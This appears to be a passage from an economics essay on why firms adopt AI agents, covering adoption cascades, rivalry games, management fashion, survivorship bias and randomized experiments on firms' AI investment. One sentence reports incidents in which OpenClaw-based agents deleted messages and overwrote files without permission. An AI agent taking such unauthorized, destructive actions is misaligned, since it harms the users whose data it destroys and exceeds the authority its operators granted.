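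Inference and rivalry often lead to the same behaviour, but a firm can have one motive without the other. A shop in Norway, for example, might learn from a shop in Portugal that doesn't compete with it. In *Innovation without Borders?*, Baumann, Cullen and colleagues (2026) used an experiment to measure how firms' AI investment plans respond to news of other firms' investment. They note that a monopolist could learn from others but would have no competitor to keep up with. They still found it hard to separate the two motives, because a firm's closest competitors are often also the firms whose experience is most relevant to it.

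Bad news also affects the two kinds of wave differently. An informational cascade doesn't get stronger as it grows, so a little public evidence can break it. When adoption by others directly makes holding out worse for a firm, each new adopter makes the wave harder to stop. A shop might fully believe the regulator's unfavourable report and still keep its agent because its competitors have kept theirs.

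### Two games

Rivalry can make firms rush even when none of them copies the others. Suppose two competing shops each choose either to wait for better safeguards or to rush by granting an agent broad authority now. The table shows what a shop earns, in arbitrary units, in two versions of the game. The versions differ only in whether there is a prize for rushing alone.

| The shop's choice | If the rival waits | If the rival rushes |
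|---|---|---|
| Wait (in either game) | 3 | 1 |
| Rush, with a prize for being alone | 4 | 2 |
| Rush, with no prize for being alone | 2 | 2 |

With the prize, a shop that rushes earns 4 instead of 3 if its rival waits, and 2 instead of 1 if its rival rushes, so it is one unit better off rushing whatever the rival does. Both shops therefore rush and earn 2 each, although they would have earned 3 each if both had waited. This is the prisoner's dilemma from game theory, in which two parties each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off.

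Without the prize, a shop that rushes alone earns 2, less than the 3 it would earn by waiting, perhaps because the customers it attracts are worth less than the extra risk of fraud. But a shop that waits while its rival rushes earns only 1, because it loses customers. If the shop thinks the rival will rush with probability q, it expects to earn 3 − 2q by waiting and 2 by rushing, so it should rush if q is more than one half. The shops might both wait or both rush, and in either case neither would gain by switching alone.

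Economists call it strategic complementarity when one firm's gain from acting rises as others act. Without the prize, a shop's gain from rushing is −1 if its rival waits and +1 if its rival rushes, while with the prize it is +1 either way. Only the shops without a prize are imitating each other, because their choices depend on what each expects the other to do. An outsider who saw two competitors launch agents a month apart could not tell which of these situations they were in.

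The remedies differ as well. Shops that compete for a prize would gain nothing from better information about each other. Even if both promised to wait, each would earn more by breaking the promise, so a remedy has to change the payoffs. A penalty of 1.5 for granting broad authority without safeguards would reduce the payoff for rushing alone to 2.5 and for rushing together to 0.5, and both shops would wait. Legal liability for the harm an agent causes could have the same effect.

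Without a prize, each shop will wait if it is sure enough that the other will. A common date for introducing agents might be enough, or a standard that specifies which safeguards should come first. Accurate news might also be enough. If each shop believes that the other's agent makes payments without approval, when both still have clerks approving every payment, publishing what the agents can actually do would remove the reason to rush. Competition law restricts agreements between rivals, so they have to be careful about arranging any of this privately, and a regulator or standards body may be better placed to do it.

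*Cognitive Debt* (2026) extends the same reasoning to a whole economy. In its model, anyone who produces less than the average incurs a penalty, such as lower wages or a worse ranking, in proportion to the shortfall. When others use AI heavily, the average rises, which gives each person a reason to use it heavily too, so people use more AI than would be best for everyone together. In equilibrium, everyone produces the average amount and nobody is penalized. The fear of falling behind could therefore drive a wave of adoption even if researchers never found a firm that had fallen behind.

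Rushing in either game also does not always meet the definition of premature adoption. Once the rival has rushed, rushing has the higher expected value for the shop, so it is not premature, even though both shops would have been better off if both had waited. When there is no prize, a shop does adopt prematurely if it rushes because it carelessly overestimated the chance that its rival would rush.

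### How well the models fit agents

In the cascade model, firms choose in a fixed order and each sees every earlier choice. But firms considering agents often decide in the same few months, before they can see what the others have done. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that a strict order isn't necessary, and that a firm needs to see only the running difference between adoptions and refusals. Simultaneous decisions still weaken cascades. If 11 shops with trials that are right 70% of the time all decide before seeing one another's choices, the majority will be right 92% of the time. Shops that wait to see those 11 choices will have a much better guide than the first two choices in a sequence could give them. Decisions made by many firms at once can therefore be more informative than decisions made one after another, provided that each firm has run its own trial.

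Firms can also choose when to decide, and in a model of pure inference each would like to let others go first. A firm that waits a year can learn from its competitors' choices before making its own. Fear of missing out on customers pushes firms to decide sooner, which is one way rivalry could cause haste that inference alone would not.

The model's assumption that firms see only choices, never results, is less realistic when firms are adopting agents. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) mentions incidents in which agents built with OpenClaw deleted messages without permission and overwrote files without adequate warning or backup. In the paper's simulation of 300 firms, a language model makes each firm's decisions, and firms can learn about earlier incidents, insurance claims and business failures as well as their peers' adoption. About 75% of the firms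 still ended up using AI when no insurance was available. No real managers took part, so the result is weak evidence of how firms would weigh such news, but the simulation is closer to real firms' situation than a line of shops that see only one another's choices.

Bikhchandani and colleagues proved that firms in a wrong cascade eventually settle on the right choice if they receive a steady supply of independent public signals. News about agents is neither steady nor independent, because firms can omit their losses and several articles may repeat the same story. Rare losses take the longest to become known, so other firms' results are better evidence about whether an agent saves time than about how much authority it can safely have.

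Firms can also grant an agent authority in steps, whereas the shops in the cascade could only adopt or refuse. A shop might let its agent pay refunds of up to $50, then $100, then $500 as it gains experience. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a firm that can deploy AI at once, run a pilot or wait. Rapid technical progress makes AI more valuable, but it also gives the firm more reason to delay irreversible commitments. High uncertainty alone doesn't justify a pilot in the model. For a shop, a pilot is worth running only if the results could change what it does next. A good pilot makes the shop's own evidence more accurate, and when that evidence is 90% accurate, only 6% of cascades are wrong.

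Firms also reveal more to each other when they can make finer choices. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that when people can choose from a continuous range of actions, their behaviour generally converges on the right one. A shop that mostly follows its competitors might still set a limit of $80 when they allow $100 because its own trial was slightly disappointing. Later shops could infer from the lower figure that the trial had gone less well, and take that into account.

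A firm's choice of how much authority to give an agent can inform other firms only if they can see the limit, and usually they can't. They see only whether the firm adopted an agent, so the conditions for a cascade return. If firms published their agents' spending limits, others could learn how cautious they were, not just whether they adopted.

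## Management fashion and the rewards for following it

Managers seldom see firsthand how other firms use AI agents. They hear about it from consultants, software sellers, conference speakers and journalists, most of whom benefit when interest in new methods is high. Researchers of management fashion study how these people come to agree that a technique is the one to adopt, and what a firm gains by adopting it while they still agree.

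### Who makes a technique fashionable

A management fashion is a passing collective belief that a technique is new, efficient and at the forefront of practice. Abrahamson (1996), in *Management Fashion*, traced such beliefs to people's expectations that managers will use the most efficient means to important ends and keep finding better means. Because it is often unclear which technique is most efficient, managers can meet these expectations by using one that others believe in. The belief has to change from time to time, because a manager who used the same methods for 30 years would not seem to be making progress.

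Abrahamson used the term "fashion setters" for the consulting firms, management gurus, business publications and business schools that supply new techniques. Software vendors and research firms such as Gartner play a similar role in information technology. Producing a fashion takes four steps.

1. Creation: somebody invents a technique, or rediscovers an old one. Abrahamson thought that practising managers probably create most of them.
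2. Selection: fashion setters choose a technique that they think managers will want.
3. Processing: they work out the argument for it. They might warn managers of a gap in their firm's performance, then point to a few successful companies that use the technique.
4. Dissemination: they spread the argument through books, magazines and courses, ideally before their competitors do.

Quality circles, meetings at which workers discuss how to improve the product, came into fashion and went out again in the 1980s. By one estimate that Abrahamson cites, 90% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies, adopted them between 1980 and 1982. The number of articles about them began to fall after 1983 and was back to its old level by 1986. A later survey indicated that more than 80% of the Fortune 500 adopters had dropped them by 1987.

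A technique can rise and fall like this without being only a fashion. Abrahamson points out that a regulator might require it and later withdraw the rule, or the problem it solved might go away. Managers in the early 1980s also had a real problem, because Japanese competitors were taking business from American firms. For Abrahamson, the main difference between fashions in management and fashions in clothes is that a dress only has to look beautiful and modern, while managers also want a technique that will help them with changes in technology and markets.

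Competition for status can keep the cycle going. Firms with a high reputation adopt a new technique partly to stand out, so they need something else once other firms have copied it. If every retailer has a refund agent, a leading retailer could stand out by letting its agent do more without approval or by moving on to a different technology. In the first case, fashion would affect how much authority agents get as well as how many firms use them.

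### Fads, fashions and free choice

In *Managerial Fads and Fashions*, Abrahamson (1991) objected that most research on innovation assumed that innovations that spread benefited the firms that adopted them. The article gave four explanations for why a technique spreads through a group of similar firms. They differ in whether the impulse to adopt comes from inside or outside the group, and in whether firms imitate each other.

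| Source of the impulse | Firms do not imitate | Firms imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the group | Efficient choice: a shop adopts a refund agent because its own figures show a saving | Fad: a shop adopts one because other shops have |
| Outside the group | Forced selection: a parent company requires the shop to adopt one | Fashion: a shop adopts one because consultants recommend it |

Fischer, George and Hirschheim (2013), in *Perspectives On The Adoption / Rejection Of Innovative Technologies Revisited*, added two cases in which the influence comes from a whole group of outside firms. Suppliers may adopt a system because their customers have begun to use it, or one industry may learn of a technique from another through professional networks. Fischer and colleagues needed a combination of explanations to account for which of seven clients and providers of outsourced IT services had adopted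 a new kind of software for managing outsourcing contracts.

The difference between a fad and a fashion matters for the argument about agents. If ten shops follow the same consultant's advice, they may all adopt agents in the same month without knowing about one another. They would look like a herd to an outsider, but they did not copy each other, because each would have adopted even if the other nine had refused. Their decisions depend on other firms' adoption only if the consultant's advice does, for instance when its main argument is that everyone else is adopting.

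### The story around a new technology

Information technology needs more explaining than a quality circle, because buyers may not know what a new kind of system is for. *The Organizing Vision in Information Systems Innovation* (Swanson and Ramiller, 1997) describes how vendors, consultants, journalists and users develop a shared story, or "organizing vision", about a new technology. The story helps firms understand the technology, gives them a respectable reason to buy it, and brings together the people needed to sell, install and run it.

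Swanson and Ramiller thought that the shared story about a technology matters from the beginning of its adoption. They disagreed with the view that early adopters choose for practical reasons and only later adopters follow social expectations. The story takes shape mainly while the first firms are adopting, and the more hesitant firms that follow rely on it to make sense of the technology. If the story remains vague, the technology will probably spread more slowly.

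Application service providers, which ran business software for their customers and delivered it over a network, are one example. *20 Years Old but Still a Teenager?* (Kim and Miranda, 2018) cites research by Currie, who found that an incoherent story held back adoption of the service and eventually contributed to its demise. Kim and Miranda considered organizing vision theory to be at an intermediate stage of development at best. *Organizing vision revisited and reimagined for a changing world* (Swanson, Ramiller and Wang, 2025) reviews more than 150 publications that refer to the theory, covering some 46 technologies, and finds that it has had little influence outside research on information systems.

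The story told about agents could affect how much authority firms give them. Gartner (2025) describes five stages in the development of business software. The first is an assistant that depends on human input. The next three are agents that complete whole tasks, agents that work together within one application, and networks of agents that work across many applications. In the last stage, at least half of knowledge workers learn to create, use or govern agents. A shop whose agent recommends refunds for a clerk to approve would seem stuck near the beginning, even if this arrangement is best for its business. When independence is presented as progress, it is easy to forget that the firm can choose how much autonomy to allow.

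### What fashionable management techniques bring

Staw and Epstein (2000), in *What Bandwagons Bring*, tested whether firms gain anything from following management fashions. They studied 100 of the largest US industrial companies and three techniques popular in the early 1990s: total quality management, self-managed teams and employee empowerment. To measure how closely the public linked a company to these techniques, they counted press articles that mentioned the company together with the techniques and adjusted for the company's size. Because a company that is good at publicity gets more coverage of every kind, they also calculated what share of the company's press coverage mentioned the techniques.

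Articles don't show what a company has done, so Staw and Epstein added a measure from two other researchers. Those researchers had interviewed senior managers about their companies' quality programmes and excluded companies that had made too little effort. By this standard, 36 of the 100 companies had put a quality programme in place.

Neither press coverage nor an actual quality programme predicted any change in profitability over periods of three to five years. Both predicted a better reputation in *Fortune* magazine's annual survey of executives, outside directors and financial analysts, even after Staw and Epstein allowed for size, profits and earlier reputation. Between 1991 and 1995, companies with a quality programme gained about 0.35 points more than similar companies without one, when the average score was 6.67 out of 10. Coverage and the programme each helped a company's reputation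 independently of the other, so the people who answered the survey were not responding to publicity alone.

Chief executives also received more salary and bonus when the press linked their companies to the techniques, and when the companies had real quality programmes. Their long-term pay, such as shares and options, did not rise. Staw and Epstein suggested this was because long-term pay usually depends on meeting performance goals. If they are right, a chief executive paid mostly in salary and bonus has more to gain from announcing an agent programme than one paid mostly in shares.

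The techniques may have done more good than these results suggest. Staw and Epstein noted that they might have found benefits if they had looked at individual factories, or at defects and customer satisfaction instead of company profits. If most large companies improve their quality at once, each will also find it harder to earn more than the others by doing so. As with the banks Deephouse studied, the rewards do not show why managers conformed.

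### What fashionable technologies bring

In *The Surprising Impact of Fashions in Information Technology*, Wang (2010) asked similar questions about eight technologies, including e-commerce, data warehouses and systems for managing customer relationships. The study followed 109 companies from the Fortune 500 lists of 1994 to 2003. Wang could separate talk from action because the companies reported each year how much they planned to spend on each technology.

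| What the company did | Reputation the next year | Chief executive's pay the next year | Company's performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeared in the press with a fashionable technology | Higher | Higher | No difference |
| Invested in a fashionable technology | Higher | Higher | Lower the next year, higher by the third year |

When the number of articles linking a company to a fashionable technology rose by 1%, its reputation score was 0.52% higher the following year and its chief executive's pay was about 0.27% higher. Reputation rose with coverage whether or not the company had invested in the technology. Each $1 million invested was associated with about $45,000 more in pay for the chief executive, regardless of the company's performance, and with a gain of 0.66 points in reputation on a ten-point scale. That reputation rate cannot hold for large investments, since $14 million would take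 a company from the bottom of the scale to the top.

The improvement in the third year is strong evidence that not every fashion is empty. Wang found that most of the eight technologies became part of companies' ordinary work after the excitement had passed, whereas many companies gained little from quality circles and later dropped them. Abrahamson (1996), in *Management fashion, academic fashion, and enduring truths*, had complained that both critics and admirers of the theory missed the possibility that a fashion could have substance. Abrahamson wrote that fashions deserve attention because they are not only a matter of psychology and social pressure.

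A poor first year is therefore weak evidence that a firm should not have adopted agents. Suppose an agent programme costs a firm $3 million in its first year, breaks even in its second and earns $4 million in its third. If the firm judged the programme after 12 months, it would cancel it and miss $4 million of later profit without avoiding any further loss.

Applying Wang's result to agents requires caution. It is an average across eight technologies, and some may have paid off much better than others. Companies that expected to grow may also have been more willing to invest, in which case some of the later improvement would have happened anyway. The technologies also carried a different kind of risk. A badly chosen data warehouse wastes money, but an agent could pay false claims overnight, with no one watching. If an agent's main danger is a rare, very large loss, most firms could report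 good results by the third year even if that loss had ruined a few others.

Wang also found that companies gained no reputation from technologies whose press coverage had already peaked. A firm that wants to be admired for adopting a technology therefore has to do so while interest is still growing, probably before anyone has much experience of what goes wrong. If it waits for better safeguards, it might lose the admiration but keep the practical benefits. This gives firms a reason to be seen using agents early. However, Wang did not measure how much companies relied on the new systems or what they allowed the systems to do, so the study can't show that anyone admires a firm more for removing human approval.

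### The failures that nobody sees

Fashion setters often argue from success stories, and many of the firms that could serve as counterexamples have disappeared. *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (Denrell, 2003) showed that a risky practice can look good when failures are missing from the sample, even if the practice has no effect on average performance. Suppose 100 firms take a gamble that is equally likely to make or lose $1 million, while another 100 avoid it and break even. Both groups average about zero. If the losers close, every gambler that remains has made $1 million, and a researcher who studies only surviving firms will conclude that the gamble raises profits.

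When failed firms are missing from the evidence, a bad practice can even look better than a good one. Suppose that 100 online shops give a refund agent broad authority and another 100 give one narrow authority, with the same monthly gains and risks as in the earlier example. A shop closes if it suffers the $2 million loss under broad authority, but survives the $200,000 loss under narrow authority.

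| Authority | Shops at the start | Still open after a year | Average result of shops still open | Average result of all shops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 100 | 37 | +$1,200,000 | −$474,000 |
| Narrow | 100 | 100 | +$456,000 | +$456,000 |

A consultant who visited every open shop would find that those granting broad authority had earned more than twice as much as those granting narrow authority, and could honestly recommend broad authority. Yet a shop that followed this advice would do $930,000 worse on average than one that granted narrow authority. Narrow authority would look better only if the consultant also included at least 15 typical closed shops out of the 63.

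Large firms rarely close because of one bad project. They can end it quietly or change their approach, which leaves other firms little to learn from. Hidden failures, like unannounced decisions not to adopt, can therefore bias a cascade towards adoption. They matter most when firms decide how much authority to grant agents, because broad authority has the widest range of results.

Better records would not fully solve the problem, because people would still judge decisions by their results. Krakovsky (2004), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that Denrell had the idea about missing failures at a seminar on people who had founded several companies. The speaker praised their persistence and ability to win support from sceptics, and Denrell realised that a person would need the same qualities to fail spectacularly. A manager who persuades a doubtful board to let an agent make payments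 has those qualities too, whether or not the agent is ready.

### The fashion for agents

Gartner has both criticised and encouraged the fashion for agents. In June 2025 its analyst Anushree Verma said that most agent projects were early experiments, driven mostly by hype and often misapplied. Gartner advised firms to use agents only where they brought clear value. Two months later, in a press release that again quoted Verma, it told executives at software companies that they had three to six months to settle their plans for agents or risk falling behind. Gartner predicted that 40% of business applications would include agents for specific tasks by the end of 2026, up from less than 5%. In its best case, agents would account for more than $450 billion of software revenue by 2035.

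The two messages are compatible, since a software company may need a plan for agents even if most of its customers' first projects are poor. But the second message closely resembles the arguments that Abrahamson described, with a gap in performance, a short deadline and a threat to those who ignore it. Both press releases also advertise Gartner's conferences and its reports for clients, so Gartner can gain from managers' interest in agents whether it encourages or warns them. The press picks up its messages quickly. Cyprus Mail's *Over 40 per cent of agentic AI projects will be scrapped* (2025) carried the June warning within four days, alongside news that Salesforce and Oracle were putting billions of dollars into agents.

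If software companies follow the advice, their customers may receive agents in products they already use. A retailer could then have an agent in its customer service software without having copied another retailer. It would still have to decide whether to switch the agent on and what permissions to give it.

In a poll of 3,412 people who attended a Gartner webinar in January 2025, only 19% said their organisation had invested significantly in agents. Another 42% said it had invested conservatively, 8% said it had invested nothing, and the remaining 31% were waiting or unsure. People who attend such a webinar are probably more interested in agents than most, so the share of all firms making large investments may well have been lower.

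Many of these purchases may not have been agents. Gartner estimated in mid-2025 that only about 130 of the thousands of vendors were genuine, which is fewer than one in 15 if "thousands" means at least 2,000. The share of customers with a genuine agent could be much higher, because a few large vendors may serve most of the market. The underlying models have also improved greatly since then, so a product that was only a renamed chatbot may now be able to act.

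Relabelling makes sense for a vendor if customers want to be associated with agents. Wang's results suggest that they might, because a company can gain reputation when the press links it to a fashionable technology, even one it has not bought. A retailer that renames its chatbot an agent gets some of the reward for looking modern without any new risk of false payments.

Firms that announce agents without adopting them may harm the firms that imitate them. If eight of ten retailers that announce agents have only renamed their chatbots, an eleventh that tries to keep up by letting its agent pay refunds without human approval will be copying something that at most two of them have done.

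Executives can now spread such messages without a consultant or a magazine. Abrahamson and Piazza argue in *A Review of the Fads and Fashion Literature* that social media has radically changed how managers find new practices and how those practices spread. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, posted a staff memo on X. Teams had to show why AI could not do the work before asking for more people, and Lütke asked them to imagine their area with autonomous agents already on the team. Later that month Luis von Ahn, the chief executive of the language-learning company Duolingo, announced that the company would be "AI-first" and would gradually stop using contractors for work that AI could handle.

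Such a mandate may reflect a real advantage, especially in software companies, whose staff can test AI on their own work every day. It may also earn its author a reputation for being ahead. The two memos came within weeks of each other, but one did not necessarily prompt the other, since both companies had access to the same improving models. That reputation isn't guaranteed. Duolingo's announcement drew heavy criticism from users, and von Ahn wrote in May that he did not see AI as replacing what the company's employees did.

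A mandate to use AI does not set how much an agent may do without approval. Managers who have to show quick savings could still respond to it by giving agents broader authority, because paying a clerk to check every refund costs money. A department that has to report only how many people use AI can meet the mandate with an agent that just makes suggestions.

Survey respondents' admiration for firms that announce agents does not show that investors reward the announcements. In Staw and Epstein's study, financial analysts were as impressed by fashionable techniques as executives were, but the techniques had no significant effect on ratings of a company's financial soundness or its value as a long-term investment. Neither Staw and Epstein nor Wang measured share prices. If a firm's share price rises after it announces an agent, investors may like the fashion, or they may expect the agent to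 cut costs. To test whether investors encourage firms to give agents broad authority, researchers could compare share returns after announcements by similar firms with similar expected savings. Some of the firms would have said that the agent acts alone, and the others that a person approves its actions. Higher returns for the first group would suggest that investors value autonomy itself.

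## Experiments on whether firms copy each other's AI investment

Firms that adopt AI agents at the same time may have copied one another, or they may have responded to the same falling prices or sales campaign. To tell the difference, researchers need either a record of everything else that could have influenced the firms or an experiment. Economists have run at least three experiments in which they told randomly chosen firms how many similar firms were using or investing in AI.

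### The reflection problem

In *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, Manski (1993) called this difficulty the reflection problem. A researcher sees that the members of a group behave alike and wants to know whether the group's behaviour influences each member. In a later lecture, *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (2006), he compared this to watching a person and their mirror image move at almost the same moment. Someone who knew nothing about optics couldn't tell whether the image moves the person, the person moves the image, or something else moves both, even after watching more people in front of more mirrors.

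Manski contrasted two explanations for similar behaviour within a group. In an endogenous effect, a shop becomes more likely to adopt an agent because more of its group has adopted one. In a correlated effect, shops adopt together because they are alike or face the same conditions, such as rising wages or pressure from the same salesperson. Researchers cannot tell the two apart from adoption figures alone. Manski also found that researchers can infer nothing about the group's influence unless they already know who belongs to the group. This is a practical obstacle to studying agent adoption, because a small online shop might compare itself with other small shops, the country's largest retailer, or the software companies its founder reads about.

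The speed of adoption doesn't show whether firms copy each other either. New technologies often spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, and researchers have often read this S-shaped curve as a sign of contagion. Van den Bulte and Lilien (2001), in *Medical Innovation Revisited*, point out that a steadily falling price can produce the same curve. Suppose the most that shops would pay for a refund agent follows a bell curve, with an average of $500 a month and a standard deviation of $100, and the price falls by $100 every quarter. The share of shops that have bought one rises from about 2% at $700 to 16% at $600, 50% at $500, 84% at $400 and 98% at $300. Almost every shop adopts the agent within a year, although none knows what the others have done.

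### Doctors and a new antibiotic

Van den Bulte and Lilien re-examined *Medical Innovation*, one of the best-known studies of contagion, in which Coleman, Katz and Menzel traced how 125 doctors in four small Illinois cities adopted the antibiotic tetracycline in the 1950s. Researchers had long cited the study as evidence that people adopt new things because their contacts have.

The original analysis had left out the drug companies' marketing. Lederle, which launched the first tetracycline product in November 1953, budgeted for 105 mailings to every physician in the United States in the first year. It also placed 26 advertisements in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* and sent sales representatives to doctors' offices. Doctors needed little reassurance from colleagues, because tetracycline closely resembled drugs they already prescribed, had fewer side effects and cost patients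 the same. When Van den Bulte and Lilien added advertising data to the original records, the apparent effect of other doctors' prescribing disappeared.

The doctors' own accounts were more mixed. When asked what had first influenced them, 57% named sales representatives and 7% named colleagues. But 28% named colleagues as their last source of information before adopting, and only 5% named sales representatives. Researchers have since disputed whether contagion vanishes from these data. *The Role of Targeted Communication and Contagion in Product Adoption* studied a different market, physicians in Manhattan, and found that contagion persisted after controls for salespeople and other marketing, though it added only about 11% to the effect of marketing.

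Contagion among professionals may well be real, but a study that omits marketing can badly overstate it. Vendors of AI agents also market to many firms at once, and outside researchers rarely see the vendors' sales records.

### Telling Italian firms about their peers

An experiment avoids the problem by randomly choosing which firms learn about their peers. Informed and uninformed firms then have, on average, the same needs, costs and salespeople, so a difference in their plans must come from the information or from chance. Statistical tests calculate how likely chance alone would be to produce a difference at least that large.

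Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025), in *The Innovation Race*, added an experiment to a Bank of Italy survey of firms with at least 20 employees. About 3,000 firms estimated what share of firms of similar size in their sector used robots, AI or both. Half of them then saw the actual share, calculated from the previous year's survey. All the firms then forecast their competitors' adoption by 2027 and reported their own plans.

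Among firms that saw no figures, 93% guessed at least 2.5 percentage points too low, and the average guess was 24.6 points below the survey figure. Cullen and colleagues measured the error only in this group because most firms filled in the questionnaire unsupervised, and some firms that saw the figures seem to have gone back and corrected their guesses. The survey figure was also imperfect because it counted firms that in 2024 were only planning to start by the end of the year, and some of them may never have started.

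| Firms planning to use the technology by 2027 | Not informed | Effect of the information |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | 37.6% | +6.7 points |
| Predictive AI | 48.1% | +2.1 points, not significant |
| Generative AI | 52.2% | −0.2 points, not significant |

The result for robots would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.029). The AI results are too imprecise to rule out a modest effect, since the 90% confidence intervals extend to increases of 7.4 points for predictive AI and 5.1 points for generative AI. Cullen and colleagues suggest that firms may have responded less to news about AI because so many already planned to use it, or because their competitors were mostly still experimenting with it. A firm has less reason to hurry if its competitors are trying out a chatbot than if they run whole production lines with robots.

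Another possible explanation is that the experiment showed firms one combined figure for robots and AI. A manufacturer that found the figure surprisingly high could have concluded that its competitors had more robots than it thought, and left its AI plans unchanged.

### Firms in twelve countries

Baumann and colleagues ran an experiment in the last quarter of 2025 through a survey by the European Central Bank (ECB) and the European Commission. The 3,316 firms came from twelve EU countries, and more than half had fewer than 15 workers. Each firm estimated what share of similar firms had invested in AI by June 2025, first in its own country and then in Germany, France and Italy. Half of the firms then received the survey figures for both shares.

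Firms had again guessed too low, by an average of 14 points for their own country and 7 points for the three large economies. Firms that heard the figures planned to put 10.13% of their investment over the next 12 months into AI, compared with 8.33% for firms that did not. For a firm that invests €1 million a year, the difference is €18,000. A gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand experiments.

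Baumann and colleagues also estimated, in two stages, how much a firm's investment plans depend on what it expects its peers to do. Simply comparing firms with high and low expectations would not show this, because a manager who is enthusiastic about AI may both plan to invest and expect competitors to do the same.

1. They measured how far the information moved firms' expectations, by comparing informed and uninformed firms that had started with similar errors.
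2. They related firms' own plans only to the part of their expectations that the information had moved. Enthusiastic managers were about equally common in both groups, so their enthusiasm could not produce the result.

Suppose two firms both guess 10 points too low, and only one hears the true figure. If the informed firm then expects 4 points more investment by its peers than the other firm does, and plans to put 2 points more of its own investment into AI, the effect is half a point of planned AI investment for each point of expected peer investment. The statistical method combines many such comparisons across firms with errors of different sizes.

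Every informed firm heard both figures, but the firms had made different mistakes in their own estimates. For example, a firm might have greatly underestimated the figure for its own country but been nearly right about the three large economies. Baumann and colleagues used this variation to separate the effects of the two expectations. For each extra percentage point of domestic peers that a firm expected to invest in AI, it planned to put 0.57 percentage points more of its own investment into AI. Expectations about Germany, France and Italy had no significant effect.

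The two-stage estimate of 0.57 may be a little high for a typical firm. On average, the information raised expectations about domestic peers by 4.3 points and planned AI investment by 1.8 points, a ratio of about 0.42. The two-stage estimate is larger partly because the estimated effect of foreign expectations is negative, which could be due to chance. It also gives more weight to firms whose expectations changed most.

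The method assumes that the information affected plans only by changing what firms expected their peers to do. The figures might also have reminded managers of AI, but a reminder should have raised plans in every firm that received them, and firms that had overestimated their domestic peers tended to lower theirs. It is harder to rule out that some managers gave the answer they thought the interviewer wanted, but they would presumably have reacted to the foreign figures too, and firms did not.

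### Competition or learning

The lack of an effect from foreign firms is consistent with both rivalry and learning. A bakery in Lisbon doesn't compete with one in Lyon, and its owner may also doubt that what works in France would work in Portugal.

Baumann and colleagues divided the firms by how much domestic competition they probably faced, to see whether the results differed. The table shows how many percentage points a firm's planned AI investment rose for each additional percentage point in the share of domestic peers it expected to invest.

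| How the firms were divided | More domestic competition | Less domestic competition |
|---|---|---|
| By turnover | 0.84 (smaller firms) | 0.43 (larger firms) |
| By market concentration | 0.80 (less concentrated) | 0.42 (more concentrated) |
| By what they sell | 0.68 (hard to trade across borders) | 0.47 (easy to trade) |
| By share of sales exported | 0.71 (lower) | 0.49 (higher) |

The effect is larger in the first column in all four rows, as expected if firms are trying to keep up with rivals. But one of the two estimates in each row is unreliable because the information changed that group's expectations too little. The four rows also divide the same firms in overlapping ways, so they are not independent evidence. Learning could produce some of the same differences, because a small firm without an IT department has more to learn from its peers than a large firm that can run its own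 tests.

If anything, the Italian results for robots point the other way. Cullen and colleagues found somewhat larger effects in more concentrated markets and among firms with high markups, which probably face less competition, but also among firms with small market shares. None of these differences was statistically significant. UCLA Anderson Review's *What Sparks Tech Adoption?*, a summary for general readers, nevertheless reported that high-markup firms were the most likely to respond, and attributed the spending on robots to fear of falling behind. Cullen and colleagues concluded more cautiously that competition was unlikely to be the only motive, because firms facing little of it also responded.

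A German experiment offers some evidence that firms treat competitors' AI adoption both as a threat and as a sign that AI is useful. *Firms' AI Adoption* (Menkhoff, 2024) describes a plan to divide about 6,000 firms into three groups. One would hear about studies that had found large productivity gains from generative AI, another would hear how common AI was in its industry, and the third would hear nothing. *Belief Updating and AI Adoption* (Menkhoff, 2025) reports that firms already using AI cut their prices when they learned about competitors' adoption, which looks like rivalry. Firms that had not yet adopted AI became more optimistic about their own business. If they had mainly feared their competitors, they should have become more pessimistic, so they probably took the news as a sign that AI could help them too.

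### Why the two AI results differ

The Italian and twelve-country experiments measured different outcomes. Cullen and colleagues tested whether information made firms more likely to use AI by 2027. Baumann and colleagues measured the share of investment that firms planned to put into AI. When they tested whether firms planned to invest anything in AI, they found no significant effect either, but 78% of the uninformed group already planned to invest something, which left little room for an increase. Information about peers may therefore affect how much firms spend on AI more than whether they use it, in which case the two results are compatible.

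This seems the most likely explanation because the same pattern appears within a single group of firms, but others could contribute. The twelve-country figures were about AI alone, and firms heard them at least six months after the Italian firms saw theirs, by which time AI products had improved. The samples also differed in country and size. Giving similar firms the same AI figures and asking them both questions would show how much each difference matters.

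If the explanation is right, a retailer that already has an agent could still respond to its competitors by expanding what the agent does. But spending is a poor measure of how much authority an agent has. The retailer might spend another €18,000 on a system that only drafts replies, or on logs and fraud checks. It could also give the agent more authority without spending anything, by no longer requiring a clerk's approval.

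### Firms that underestimate their rivals

Firms in both experiments underestimated how many of their competitors had adopted AI, and accurate information made them plan to invest more. In one version of the imitation argument, firms make the opposite mistake, because publicity leads them to overestimate what their competitors are doing and they rush to match it. If the experimental results also hold for agents, ignorance about competitors has been slowing adoption.

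Cullen and colleagues suggest that firms' beliefs went out of date because AI adoption was growing so quickly. The share of Italian firms using AI rose from about 14% in 2024 to 28% in 2025. Some firms may also have kept their AI projects quiet to protect an advantage. Such secrecy leads other firms to underestimate adoption, whereas unreported failures and unannounced decisions not to adopt lead them to overestimate it.

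Both research teams think firms may invest too little because they underestimate how widely their peers use new technologies, and propose that governments tell firms the actual figures. However, neither team measured whether the additional investment would pay off, and even an accurate figure can lead a firm to spend too much.

Firms could underestimate how many competitors use agents and still overestimate how much those agents are allowed to do. Suppose a retailer believes that 15% of similar shops have refund agents and that most of these agents pay customers without approval. In fact, 30% have them, but clerks approve almost every payment. If the retailer learned only that 30% have agents, it might buy one and let it pay refunds without approval, whereas if it also learned about the clerks, it might buy one and keep a clerk to approve payments. Firms weren't asked in either experiment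 what they believed competitors' agents were allowed to do.

Firms may also overestimate how far ahead other countries are. Baumann and colleagues found that firms in all twelve countries thought AI investment was more common in Germany, France and Italy than at home, although six of the countries were above the average for those three. Firms still underestimated how common investment was in the three large economies, so they exaggerated those economies' lead but not their level of investment. This mistake had little effect on firms' plans, which did not respond to foreign investment.

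### From plans to use

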